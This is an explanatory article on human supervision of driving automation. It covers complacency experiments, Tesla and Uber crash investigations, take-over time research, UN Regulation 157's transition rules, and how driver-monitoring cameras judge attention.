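In the best-known experiment of this kind, published by Parasuraman and two colleagues in 1993, people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while an automated system monitored the engines. They caught only about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when it kept switching between more and less reliable. People who only had to monitor the engines did well. A driver who picks up a phone to relieve boredom is therefore likely to become complacent, while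 one who does nothing but supervise the car still faces the vigilance decrement.

### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

Even a driver who keeps watching the road may not act. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments at Volvo Cars with 106 drivers. The most striking result comes from 76 of them, whose reactions Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) later analysed in more detail in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*.

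Each driver sat at the wheel of a Volvo that appeared to drive itself but was controlled by a safety driver in the back seat, which allowed the researchers to make the "automation" highly reliable. For 30 minutes the Volvo followed another car at up to 70 km/h (43 mph). Then the car in front swerved out of the lane, revealing either an inflatable car or a rubbish bag about 60 metres ahead. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning, and the driver had about three seconds to avoid a collision.

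The researchers had told the 76 drivers to supervise the car at all times and that it might not respond to objects in the lane. Sixty of them had received classroom training. Drivers who looked away for too long got reminders on the dashboard, and 30 drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 drivers, or 28 per cent, hit the object.

| Group | Drivers | Hit the object |
|---|---|---|
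| Had to keep hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| Could take hands off the wheel | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| Inflatable car in the lane | 30 | 8 (27%) |
| Rubbish bag in the lane | 46 | 13 (28%) |
| High trust in the car to handle the situation | 46 | 21 (46%) |
| Medium trust | 4 | 0 |
| Low trust | 26 | 0 |

All but one of the drivers had their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. Most had already noticed something odd, because the object had come briefly into view at the top of a rise about 11 seconds before they reached it. Drivers with high and low trust showed surprise at about the same time, but the low-trust drivers typically began to steer 1.9 seconds before reaching the object, and the high-trust drivers only 1.1 seconds before. About half of those who crashed never steered, and none of them braked.

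Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that these drivers were waiting for the car to act. As a driver approaches an obstacle, its image grows, and she brakes or steers when it grows faster than she expects. If she believes the car will brake, she expects the image to grow for a while first, so she lets the car get closer before acting herself. Of the drivers who crashed, 95 per cent said afterwards that they had expected the car to act.

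A camera that checked only where drivers were looking just before the collision would have classified almost all of them as attentive. Gaze over a longer period was more informative. In the half-hour before the obstacle appeared, 70 per cent of those who crashed spent relatively little time looking at the road ahead. Others stared at the centre of the road or responded slowly to reminders. Gaze can therefore help identify drivers at risk, but it cannot show whether a driver looking at a hazard understands that they must deal with it.

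The experiment has weaknesses. The drivers rated their trust after the event, so crashing may have affected their answers. With groups this small, the researchers could have missed a reduction in crashes of ten percentage points or more from keeping hands on the wheel. A driver might reasonably choose to run over a rubbish bag, although the drivers who faced a car hit the car just as often. Since none of the 76 drove manually, we don't know how many would have crashed without automation.

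The simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* compared manual drivers with drivers using hands-off partial automation. When hazards developed, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, the drivers using automation responded later and closer to a collision. Most of the manual drivers acted before the hazard had fully developed. The size of the delay may differ on real roads, since nobody can get hurt in a simulator, but its direction agrees with the test-track result.

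### Habits, surveys and system names

Observing how drivers' behavior changes as they get used to such a system takes longer than half an hour on a test track. IIHS and researchers at MIT lent cars to 20 people in Massachusetts for about a month, some of them Volvos with a Level 2 system called Pilot Assist. At first, the system made little difference to the drivers' attention. By the end of the month, those using Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel, as at the start. They were also about 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

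In a second IIHS study, published in 2024, 14 people drove a Tesla with its Autopilot system for a month. They learned how quickly they had to touch the wheel to keep a reminder from escalating, and many then went back to what they had been doing. Both groups were small, and the volunteers knew cameras were filming them, which would tend to make them behave better than usual. The studies are good evidence that habits change within weeks, but they don't measure how much more often such drivers crash.

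Some owners describe the same thing themselves. One Tesla driver interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* admitted to sometimes forgetting "to do the nudging" of the wheel because of music or a phone call. The car then beeped and switched the system off. Another driver found it hard to show the car that their hands were on the wheel without accidentally disengaging Autopilot.

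IIHS also surveyed about 600 regular users of three Level 2 systems in 2022. Fifty-three per cent of those using General Motors' Super Cruise said they were comfortable treating their vehicles as self-driving, compared with 42 per cent for Autopilot and 12 per cent for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. All three systems require the driver to watch the road throughout.

The systems' names may add to the confusion. An earlier IIHS survey gave about 2,000 drivers the names of five Level 2 systems without saying who made them. Forty-eight per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", and no more than a third thought so for any of the other four. Tesla called its more advanced system "Full Self-Driving" for years and added "(Supervised)" only in 2024.

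More users of Super Cruise than of Autopilot said they treated their cars as self-driving, so names cannot be the whole explanation. Super Cruise allows hands-free driving on certain roads, and people may conclude that the car needs less supervision. People who want a self-driving car may also be more likely to buy one of these systems. Better names would probably prevent some misunderstandings among new owners, but the drivers in Victor and colleagues' experiments had been told the truth about their car and still expected it to act.

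### Drivers who did keep watch

Fridman and colleagues at MIT reached a more favourable conclusion in *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019). They put cameras in the cars of 21 Tesla owners and recorded about 323,000 miles of driving, 112,000 of them with Autopilot on. They then examined thousands of Autopilot disengagements for "tricky situations" that called for the driver to intervene. They concluded that the drivers had maintained a relatively high degree of "functional vigilance", meaning they noticed such situations and dealt with them.

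The drivers owned the cars and covered a far greater distance in real driving than any test-track experiment. This shows that experienced users can handle the problems they meet regularly. They may also choose sensibly when to look away, as drivers often do with phones.

However, the researchers looked at moments when Autopilot disengaged, so if a driver missed a hazard and was lucky, Autopilot stayed on and the moment never entered the sample. The distance, 112,000 miles, is also too short to show much about crashes. Even if drivers had missed nothing serious, the true rate could still have been as high as one serious miss every 37,000 miles, at 95 per cent confidence, whereas vehicles with human drivers have a police-reported crash about once every 300,000 miles. The 21 drivers were early buyers of an expensive new technology and had agreed to let researchers film them, so they may have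 been unusually careful.

In a 2021 follow-up, Morando and colleagues, also at MIT, studied where Tesla drivers looked before and after 290 Autopilot disengagements. The drivers spent less time looking at the road with Autopilot on than after they took over. This is compatible with the earlier result, because people can look away more often and still catch most problems.

Autopilot also gave its drivers plenty of practice at supervising it. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, the American Automobile Association (AAA) tested five 2019 and 2020 cars with Level 2 systems from different manufacturers, on highways and on a closed course. On public roads, AAA recorded a problem about every eight miles, or more than seven times an hour at 60 mph. The most common problem was keeping the car in its lane. Drivers have good reason to watch a car that regularly drifts towards the lane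 line, whereas the drivers in Victor and colleagues' study had just spent half an hour in a car that made almost no mistakes.

### The crash in Tempe

The people who supervised Uber's self-driving test cars were paid to watch the road. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of those cars, with a human operator at the wheel, killed Elaine Herzberg, the pedestrian in IIHS's example, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

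The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data and a camera facing the operator. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

| Time before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | Approaches at about 45 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
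| 5.6 seconds | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.6 to 1.2 seconds | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" without predicting her path correctly | Still looking down |
| 1.2 seconds | Calculates that a collision is imminent, but holds back its response for one second | Still looking down |
| About 1 second | Does not brake for her | Looks up |
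| 0.2 seconds | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 seconds | Still on course to hit her | Starts to steer |
| 0 seconds | Hits Herzberg at 39 mph | |

Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. Each time the system changed its classification of Herzberg, it also discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it could not predict her path. When only hard braking could still have prevented the crash, the system was designed to leave the response to the operator.

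The operator's phone was streaming a television show. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet, but it had not required any input from her in the 19 minutes before the crash. While the car was moving on public roads that evening, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the console. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds and passed without incident, on the same stretch of road where the crash happened about 23 minutes later.

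The operator travelled nearly 100 metres during her final five-second glance away from the road. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and firm braking, a driver can stop from 45 mph in about 61 metres. Herzberg is visible in the car's video only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same time of night could see considerably further than the video suggests. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least make the crash less severe.

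The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, but she was not new to the job or a known problem. She had completed three weeks of training and driven the route in autonomous mode 73 times, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance the previous quarter. The NTSB called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and found that Uber had done too little to guard against it.

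Uber originally put two people in each test car. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber switched to one less than five months before the crash, while other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, continued to use two. The one person in the car then had no colleague to notice if she stopped watching. Uber had cameras that could have revealed her habits, but managers rarely reviewed the recordings.

Uber's system also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Emergency braking prevented the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. This basic system, which didn't depend on the operator's attention, would probably have saved her life. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator, made Volvo's emergency braking available during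 tests and began to monitor operators' attention in real time.

### Why a better system can be harder to supervise

The danger from a supervised system depends on how often it makes an error that will cause a crash unless the driver steps in, and on how many of those errors the driver misses:

crashes per hour = dangerous errors per hour × share the driver misses

Making the system ten times as reliable reduces crashes only if the share of failures that the driver misses rises less than tenfold. This table uses invented figures to show how greater reliability can fail to reduce crashes.

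| Dangerous errors | Share the driver misses | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| One an hour | 1 in 1,000 | One every 1,000 hours |
| One every 100 hours | 1 in 5 | One every 500 hours |
| One every 10,000 hours | 1 in 2 | One every 20,000 hours |

The second system makes a hundredth as many errors as the first but crashes twice as often. If our commuter spends an hour on the motorway each working day, she has to correct the first system about once a trip, and she learns to expect it. She has to correct the second about twice a year, after months in which watching the road made no difference.

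Nobody has measured the share of errors that drivers miss across a wide range of real systems, so we can't say exactly where this danger is greatest. Mackworth's successors found that people miss more signals when signals are rare, and Victor and colleagues found that 28 per cent of drivers missed a staged failure after half an hour of good driving. That percentage shouldn't be used directly in the formula, because drivers may have more than three seconds in a real failure or may recognise it more easily.

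The effect also has a limit, because a driver can at worst miss every error. The first system in the table crashes once every 1,000 hours, so any system that makes a dangerous error less often than that is safer, even if its driver is asleep. Matching ordinary human driving is harder, because people have one police-reported crash every 300,000 miles, or about every 5,000 hours at 60 mph. The standard should be higher on motorways, which are safer than most roads.

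For systems that fall short of that standard, designers can try to keep drivers involved. Deliberately adding failures would give drivers practice, but Bainbridge warned that operators would then stop trusting the system. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that less precise lane-keeping might lead drivers to steer more often and trust the car less, though the car would lose some of the smoothness that people pay for. Victor and colleagues concluded that a car should either not rely on the driver at all or make it unmistakable that it only assists and the driver must stay actively in charge.

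## How control passes from the car back to the driver

Conditional automation (Level 3) lets the driver stop watching the road, but she has to take over when the car signals her to. If she was answering email, she has to work out what the traffic around her is doing while the car is still moving at motorway speed, whereas a driver who was supervising the car already has some idea.

### From the request to stable control

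Suppose our commuter is typing on her phone at 70 mph when the car issues a take-over request because roadworks have closed her lane ahead. She has to notice the alert, look up at the road, put down the phone, and move her hands to the wheel and her feet to the pedals. She must also work out which lane is closed and whether the van beside her is leaving a gap. Then she decides whether to brake or change lanes, and makes her first deliberate movement of the wheel or a pedal. She may need several more seconds before she is driving as steadily as if she had been driving all along.

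These stages overlap, and her hands may reach the wheel before she understands the problem. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, cites evidence that the time drivers take to get their hands and feet ready changes little across situations, perhaps because reaching for the wheel is close to a reflex. Hands on the wheel are therefore poor evidence that a driver knows what to do next.

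Take-over time usually means the time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate input. If the car gives no request, it starts at the event that requires a response. Researchers often define a deliberate input as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal through more than 10 per cent of its travel. Some researchers instead stop timing when the driver's hands return to the wheel.

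A driver can take over quickly and still drive badly. A driver who brakes hard after 1.5 seconds without checking her mirrors has a short take-over time, but the lorry behind may hit her. Another driver might take four seconds, check the mirrors and move smoothly into the open lane. Researchers also measure take-over quality, by how sharply the car brakes or swerves, how much it wanders in its lane and how close it comes to a collision.

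Researchers have not agreed on a scale for judging take-overs. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators in use, and some of them conflict. For example, many researchers calculate how soon the car would hit something if it kept its current speed and course, and record the lowest value during the take-over, called the minimum time to collision. A high value suggests a safe take-over, but a driver can also get a high value by braking so abruptly that she endangers the traffic behind.

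### What 129 studies found

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest analysis of take-over time. It combines 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. The studies supplied 520 average take-over times, each for one group of drivers under one set of conditions.

Zhang and colleagues analysed these averages in three ways. They first compared conditions within the same study, such as drivers who held a phone and drivers who did not. This gives the best evidence of cause because little else differed between the groups. They then looked for correlations across all the studies, which uses far more data but mixes experiments that differed in many ways. Finally, they fitted a linear mixed-effects model, which estimates the effect of each factor with the others held constant and allows for some studies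 producing slower times throughout.

The 520 figures averaged 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In one of the faster experiments, participants only had to brake when a red stop sign appeared, and took 0.87 seconds on average. In the slowest, the car gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

The table shows how much each factor changed the average take-over time. The model's baseline is a typical urgent situation with an audible alert, in which drivers doing a hands-free visual task took 2.15 seconds to take over.

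| Factor | Comparisons within studies | Model |
|---|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s | +1.28 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s | +0.56 s |
| Visual task, such as reading, with hands free | +0.29 s | +0.20 s |
| Other traffic to consider | +0.49 s | +0.43 s |
| Sound instead of a visual alert alone | −1.41 s | −0.51 s |
| Vibration instead of a visual alert alone | −1.41 s | −0.35 s |
| Second take-over instead of the first | −1.00 s | Not included |

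The within-study figures for traffic, sound and vibration come from five or fewer studies each, so the model's smaller estimates for the alerts are probably a better guide. The effects multiply in the model. Holding a device lengthens take-over time by 26 per cent and having to consider other traffic lengthens it by 20 per cent, so a driver holding a phone on a busy road would take 2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20 = 3.25 seconds.

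Drivers take longer to resume control when they have more time to do it. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing what drivers can do from what they feel they need to do. A driver with a minute to spare may adjust her seat and check her mirrors before she touches the controls, so a long take-over time doesn't prove that she couldn't have taken over faster.

The phone causes a more physical delay. In an experiment by some of the same researchers, moving the arms from another task to the controls took longer than noticing and understanding the alert. Zhang and colleagues recommend that drivers not use handheld devices when an urgent take-over is possible, and suggest a mounted display as a safer option.

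The overall average takeover time seems too optimistic because drivers get faster with practice. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people drove under more than one condition, and drivers took over about a second faster the second time. An owner who has not had to take over in three months is more like a participant on the first attempt.

Six studies compared the takeover times of younger and older groups, in some cases people of about 20 and people of about 70, and found no clear difference overall. Studies with older participants tended to report longer times, but this link disappeared in the model. Older people may react more slowly but still take over promptly because they are more cautious or less absorbed in what they were doing. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing drivers over 80 before applying the finding to them.

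A later review of 51 studies also found that take-over time rises with the time available, by about 1.8 per cent for each extra second. However, it associated urgent requests with longer take-over times and heavier traffic with shorter ones, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found. The size and even the direction of these effects may depend on which experiments a review includes and how it classifies them. The same review linked shorter take-over times to stronger acceleration along the road and sideways, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. Drivers who take over hastily can manoeuvre badly as a result, but an urgent situation can also cause both the haste and the crash.

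Drivers also took over about 0.6 seconds sooner when the car issued a takeover request than when they had to notice the problem themselves. A Level 2 system may never issue one. *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room* (Condon, 2026) reports that NHTSA is investigating Tesla's supervised system after crashes in which it failed to alert drivers in fog and other poor visibility. The investigation could lead to a recall of 3.2 million vehicles.

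### Why the average is a poor safety limit

If a car gave drivers exactly the average take-over time, a large share of them would not take control in time. Take-over times are also skewed, because they cannot be less than zero but some drivers take far longer than average.

One experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate shows the size of the problem. Older drivers who were reading took 4.33 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. A log-normal distribution, a common choice for skewed data, lets us estimate how many would need much longer. Its two parameters follow from the mean *m* and the standard deviation *s*:

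σ² = ln(1 + s²/m²) and μ = ln(m) − σ²/2

Here σ is 0.41 and μ is 1.38. If the distribution fits and 10,000 such drivers receive a request at the same moment, the number who have not yet acted falls as follows.

| Time since the request | Drivers who have not yet acted |
|---|---|
| 4.33 seconds (the average) | About 4,200 |
| 7 seconds | About 830 |
| 10 seconds | About 120 |

The real number of very slow drivers could be higher. Some participants in take-over experiments never respond, and researchers leave them out of the average because there is no response time to record. People in a simulator are also unlikely to be drunk or fast asleep. Zhang and colleagues point out that crashes may come from cases rarer than one in 100,000, such as a sleeping driver, and warn against using their analysis to decide how much time is safe.

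Most experiments also test emergencies, whereas many real take-overs should be routine, such as those before a motorway exit. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) reviewed 25 studies and, according to Zhang and colleagues' summary, found that experimenters gave drivers 6.4 seconds on average to take over. Drivers given 3 seconds took over in 1.14 seconds on average, and those given 7 seconds took 3.04. These figures show how fast people can act under pressure, so they are a poor guide to how long people would choose to take without it.

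In the experiment with a 60-second countdown, drivers took over after 19.8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3 seconds, so taking 25 seconds was ordinary. According to Liang and colleagues, Eriksson and Stanton concluded that seven seconds may be too short for most drivers in real take-overs.

### How far ahead the car must know its limits

The longer a driver needs to take back control, the farther ahead the car must anticipate the handover. At 70 mph, a car travels 31.3 metres every second. If the driver then has to stop, she needs another 75 metres of firm braking on a dry road.

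| Time before the driver acts | Distance travelled | Distance including braking to a stop |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 94 m | 169 m |
| 10 seconds | 313 m | 388 m |
| 25 seconds | 782 m | 857 m |

A car that gives its driver three seconds to respond must detect a situation it cannot handle from about 170 metres away. To allow an unhurried 25 seconds, it must do so from more than 850 metres. That is easy for a motorway exit, which is on the map, and perhaps possible for roadworks or fog if other vehicles or a traffic service report them, but impossible for a mattress that falls off the van in front.

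Better alerts do little to change this. If a vibrating seat saves 0.35 seconds, as the model suggests, a driver at 70 mph takes over 11 metres sooner. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend that engineers concentrate on giving drivers more time, through longer-range sensors or communication between vehicles.

### How much time to allow

The time budget is the time from the takeover request until the car reaches its limit. Seven seconds is a common choice in experiments, but the recommendations that Liang and colleagues collected range from 5 to 15 seconds. The experiments behind these recommendations differed in speed, traffic, tasks and what counted as a good result. One study that tested budgets from 3 to 60 seconds found 10 seconds acceptable, while another found that elderly drivers preferred 45 seconds over 15.

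The recommendations also depend on which time budgets the researchers tested. In eight of the eleven experiments in Liang and colleagues' table, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. Four teams compared a budget of 4 or 4.5 seconds with one of 7 to 8 seconds, and all four recommended the longer one. This suggests that four seconds is too short, but leaves open whether eight is enough. In a 2024 experiment that tested budgets of up to 15 seconds, the researchers recommended 15.

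Liang and colleagues propose that the car should adapt the budget to the driver and the situation:

time budget = predicted take-over time + buffer

The buffer gives the driver time to complete a manoeuvre after her first input, and covers errors in the prediction. In the reviewed experiments, the recommended budgets left an average buffer of 6.0 seconds on top of an average take-over time of 2.65 seconds. A car at 70 mph travels 271 metres in the combined 8.65 seconds. On average, the driver first acts less than a third of the way through the recommended budget.

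Liang and colleagues also argue that a time budget can be too long. They hypothesise that results improve as the budget grows, level off, and then slowly worsen, because a driver who sees nothing wrong may treat an early request as a false alarm. This is plausible, but nobody has yet measured where the curve peaks. A car could reduce the problem by explaining the request, for example by showing that the exit is 800 metres away.

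Adapting the time budget to the driver seems sensible for foreseeable events. A car that detects its driver holding a laptop could ask her to take over earlier than if she were looking out of the window. But a budget based on her average response would be too short on a slow day, so it has to allow for unusually slow responses. When something appears suddenly, the car can't give her extra time, however well it predicts her response.

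### The ten-second rule

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out what a car must do in each of these cases. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which do all the driving on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The original version, which took effect in January 2021, limited these systems to 60 km/h (37 mph). An amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h (81 mph) in January 2023.

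The regulation calls a take-over request a transition demand. The car must keep driving while the demand lasts. It may slow down, but it may stop only if traffic or an obstacle requires it. The demand must combine a visual signal with a sound, a physical warning such as vibration, or both. If the driver was watching a film on the car's screen, the film must stop at once. The warning must become stronger within four seconds and include a physical signal if the car is moving.

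If the driver still does not respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, in which it turns on its hazard lights and brings itself to a stop. It must normally wait at least ten seconds after the demand before doing this. The driver can still take over while the car is slowing down. A driver who needs twelve seconds will find the car already braking, which is unpleasant and may surprise the traffic behind, but is much safer than if the car stopped steering.

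The timing of the demand depends on whether the event could have been known in advance. For a planned event, such as the exit where the motorway ends, the demand must come early enough for the car to wait for the driver and still stop before it gets there. At 130 km/h (36.1 metres per second), the car covers 361 metres during a ten-second wait. Under the regulation, it should aim to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared, and stopping at that rate takes another 36.1² ÷ (2 × 4) = 163 metres. The car must therefore issue the demand at least 524 metres before the exit, unless it slows down while it waits.

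For an unplanned event, such as missing lane markings or a load that falls from a lorry, the car must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem, which may be much less than ten seconds before it gets there. At 130 km/h, the regulation requires the sensors to detect objects only 150 metres ahead, which the car covers in 4.2 seconds. Braking at 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 130 metres to stop, which leaves about half a second to react. The required range is enough for the car to stop itself but far too short for a ten-second handover. The car therefore has to deal with the obstacle itself, and the driver takes over if it cannot continue its journey.

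For severe failures, the regulation waives the ten-second wait. If an essential control unit fails, a tyre suddenly loses pressure or the brakes develop a fault, the car may begin its stopping manoeuvre immediately, since another ten seconds of driving might be more dangerous than stopping. It should still try to let the driver take over safely.

Under a separate rule, if the car can avoid an imminent collision only by braking at 5 metres per second squared or more, it must carry out an emergency manoeuvre, which can include full braking and, in some cases, swerving. The car doesn't wait for the driver to act, and afterwards it keeps driving if it can.

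*Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026), listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would exempt lane-keeping systems already approved under a broader UN regulation on automated driving.

### When the driver takes over without being asked

A driver may also take control because she dislikes what the car is doing or wants to leave the motorway early, or she may knock the wheel by accident while reaching for her bag. The car must respond at once to a deliberate action and ignore an accidental one, although both may begin with the same small movement of the wheel.

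To guard against accidental inputs, Regulation 157 requires more than one sign that the driver means to take over. Steering overrides the car only if she turns the wheel with enough force for long enough, and the threshold depends on whether she is looking at the road. Braking or accelerating switches the system off only if she is also holding the wheel. If she presses a pedal without holding the wheel, the car starts a transition demand and keeps driving. Any off switch must be protected against accidental use, for example by requiring a double press.

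These precautions can delay the car's response when a driver has spotted a danger and needs it to react immediately. Under the regulation, if she brakes harder than the car is already braking, her input takes effect unless the car detects that it would cause an imminent collision. The rule for the accelerator is stricter, and pressing it may override the car's speed control only if the system can still meet its safety requirements.

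An accidental switch-off is most dangerous if the driver does not notice it. Suppose the commuter's car is pointing one degree away from the direction of the road when its automated steering turns off at 70 mph. It drifts sideways at about 0.55 metres per second. If the car is 1.8 metres wide and centred in a 3.65-metre lane, it has just over 0.9 metres to spare on each side, so it crosses the line in 1.7 seconds. That is less than the average take-over time for drivers who know they have to respond.

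To avoid this kind of confusion, the regulation requires a visual signal when the system turns off, and a sound unless the driver has already heard one with the transition demand. It also forbids the car from switching automatically to a lesser mode that still steers or controls speed. Otherwise a driver could take the wheel, feel the car still steering and assume it was also monitoring the road, when that had just become her responsibility.

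Partial automation allows control to be more mixed between the driver and the car. A crash in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026 shows how hard this can make it to say who was driving. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver of a Tesla Model 3 had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised) on a residential street with a 30 mph limit. He then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The street ended at a junction where traffic had to turn right, but the car went straight on and hit a house at more than 70 mph, killing a person inside.

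Condon reports that the driver told police the self-driving software was on. This does not necessarily contradict the NTSB, because a car's automation can be on while the driver's foot controls its speed. Regulation 157 does not cover Tesla's Level 2 system, but it similarly defines an override as an input that takes priority over the system "while the system is still active". The NTSB's preliminary text does not specify whether the software was still steering.

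It also doesn't show whether the driver meant to press the pedal. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that he told police he had passed out, and that his phone's search history included complaints that the system was "not aggressive enough". Neither establishes what happened in the last few seconds. ABC News' *Texas man charged with manslaughter in Tesla crash that killed a woman* (2026) reports that he was arrested on a manslaughter charge.

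The NTSB is still investigating the crash and has not determined its probable cause, although The Next Web's summary says the agency found that the driver, not the software, caused it. The NTSB's data show that the software did not set the car's speed. They don't settle whether a car should accept full acceleration towards the end of a residential street from a driver who may be unconscious or may have pressed the wrong pedal.

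## How cars check that the driver is paying attention

Partial automation (Level 2) depends on the driver to watch the road, so most cars that offer it check whether she does. They use a driver monitoring system, a set of sensors and software that warns the driver or slows the car when she seems inattentive. The system can measure only outward signs, such as the force of her hands on the wheel and the direction of her gaze.

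### From the steering wheel to the eyes

The older method uses a sensor that measures torque, or twisting force, on the steering wheel. If the sensor detects none for a set time, the car warns the driver to put her hands back on the wheel. Hands on the wheel do not prove that a driver is paying attention. The sensor can also fail to detect hands that are on the wheel, because a driver who holds it lightly on a straight road may not apply enough torque to register.

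Newer systems add a small camera that faces the driver, often on the steering column. Infrared lamps light her face without dazzling her, so the camera works at night. In each image, software finds landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, and estimates from their spacing which way her head is turned. The position of her pupils then gives the direction of her eyes. The software extends this line of sight until it meets some part of the car:

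x = e + sg

Here *e* is the position of her eyes, *g* is the direction of her gaze and *s* is the distance along the line to the point *x*. Carmakers divide the driver's view into gaze zones, such as the windscreen, the instrument panel and the centre screen, and the software records whichever zone the line crosses. If the estimated direction is wrong by 5 degrees, a point 70 centimetres from her eyes shifts by 6 centimetres, which may be enough for the software to confuse the bottom of the windscreen with the top of the instrument panel.

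A timer determines when these readings trigger a warning. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes this timer in detail for Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that allows hands-free driving on certain motorways. In Ford's 2022 cars, the timer started when the driver looked away from the windscreen. After five seconds, in which a car at 70 mph covers 156 metres, a warning appeared, usually with a chime. If the driver was looking at the instrument panel, the chime came three seconds later. If the driver still didn't look up, the car added a continuous sound and a vibration. Finally, it braked to about 6 mph, or to a stop if it could not detect the lane lines.

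Some systems have a lockout, which prevents a driver who keeps ignoring warnings from switching the automation back on for the rest of the trip or longer.

The camera was an improvement on the wheel sensor alone. In 2016 a Tesla driver died in Williston, Florida, in the first fatal Level 2 crash that the NTSB investigated. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the wheel sensor had detected the driver's hands for 25 seconds of that time.

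### San Antonio: glances that reset the timer

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was driving on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, with BlueCruise in hands-free mode. A Honda CR-V had stopped in the centre lane. The Ford hit it at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone, killing the Honda's driver. Neither the Ford's driver nor its automation braked or steered away.

The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was visible from about 400 metres away, or 12 seconds' travel. An alert driver at that speed needs about 136 metres to stop. Another driver had swerved around the Honda seconds earlier.

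The monitoring system recorded where the Ford's driver looked in the last five seconds. The distances in this table are based on the assumption that the car's speed stayed constant.

| Driver looked at | Duration | Distance to the Honda at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Centre screen | 1.4 seconds | 167 m |
| Road | 0.4 seconds | 120 m |
| Centre screen | 1.6 seconds | 107 m |
| Road | 0.4 seconds | 53 m |
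| Centre screen | 1.0 second | 40 m |
| Road | 0.2 seconds | 7 m |

He looked at the road for one of the five seconds. If he had recognised the danger at the start of the first glance, when he was 120 metres away, he could have slowed to about 32 mph but not stopped in time. He later told police he had been following directions to a charging station and had seen only "a black thing".

The system rated the driver as attentive throughout these five seconds, with medium to high confidence. He never looked away for longer than 1.6 seconds at a time, and the system's timer reset whenever it detected a glance at the road of at least 0.2 seconds. Under that rule, a driver could in principle watch the road for about 4 per cent of the time without getting a warning.

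Such short glances are a poor way to spot a rare hazard. The NTSB cites a laboratory study by Kosovicheva and colleagues (2022) in which people briefly viewed road scenes, only 1 per cent of which contained a hazard. They missed sudden, obvious hazards 57 per cent of the time. A stopped car on an open motorway at night is even less expected and takes longer to recognise than something that darts into the lane.

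The system had detected some of his inattention. It warned him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, each time after he had looked away continuously for at least five seconds. The NTSB adds these looks to the last five seconds and concludes that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the final 30 seconds. That slightly overstates what the data show, because most of the first long look came before the 30-second period began. The records establish 10 to 13 seconds within that period, though he may have looked away at other times too. By either total, he looked away for at least a third of the final 30 seconds, a pattern that a timer for single glances cannot detect.

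### Philadelphia: a phone in the line of sight

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E in hands-free mode was travelling at 72.4 mph on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. Again, the Ford did not brake or steer to avoid the crash. The drivers of theElantra and the Prius both died, bringing the deaths in the two crashes to three.

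This time the monitor recorded the driver's gaze as on the windscreen throughout the last five seconds. It also saved one picture, taken two seconds before impact, in which she faced forward with her eyes open and held a dark, rectangular object that looked like a phone above the steering wheel. Her phone records show no call or text at the time, but investigators could not examine the phone to see whether she was using an app. The NTSB therefore calls phone use likely.

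Investigators then recreated her position in another Mach-E and asked a volunteer to look at a phone. The system classified his gaze as on the windscreen every time. The camera could not see the phone, and the line from his eyes through the phone continued to the windscreen. The software estimates the gaze direction, *g* in the line-of-sight formula, but cannot determine whether the driver is looking at something half a metre or a hundred metres away.

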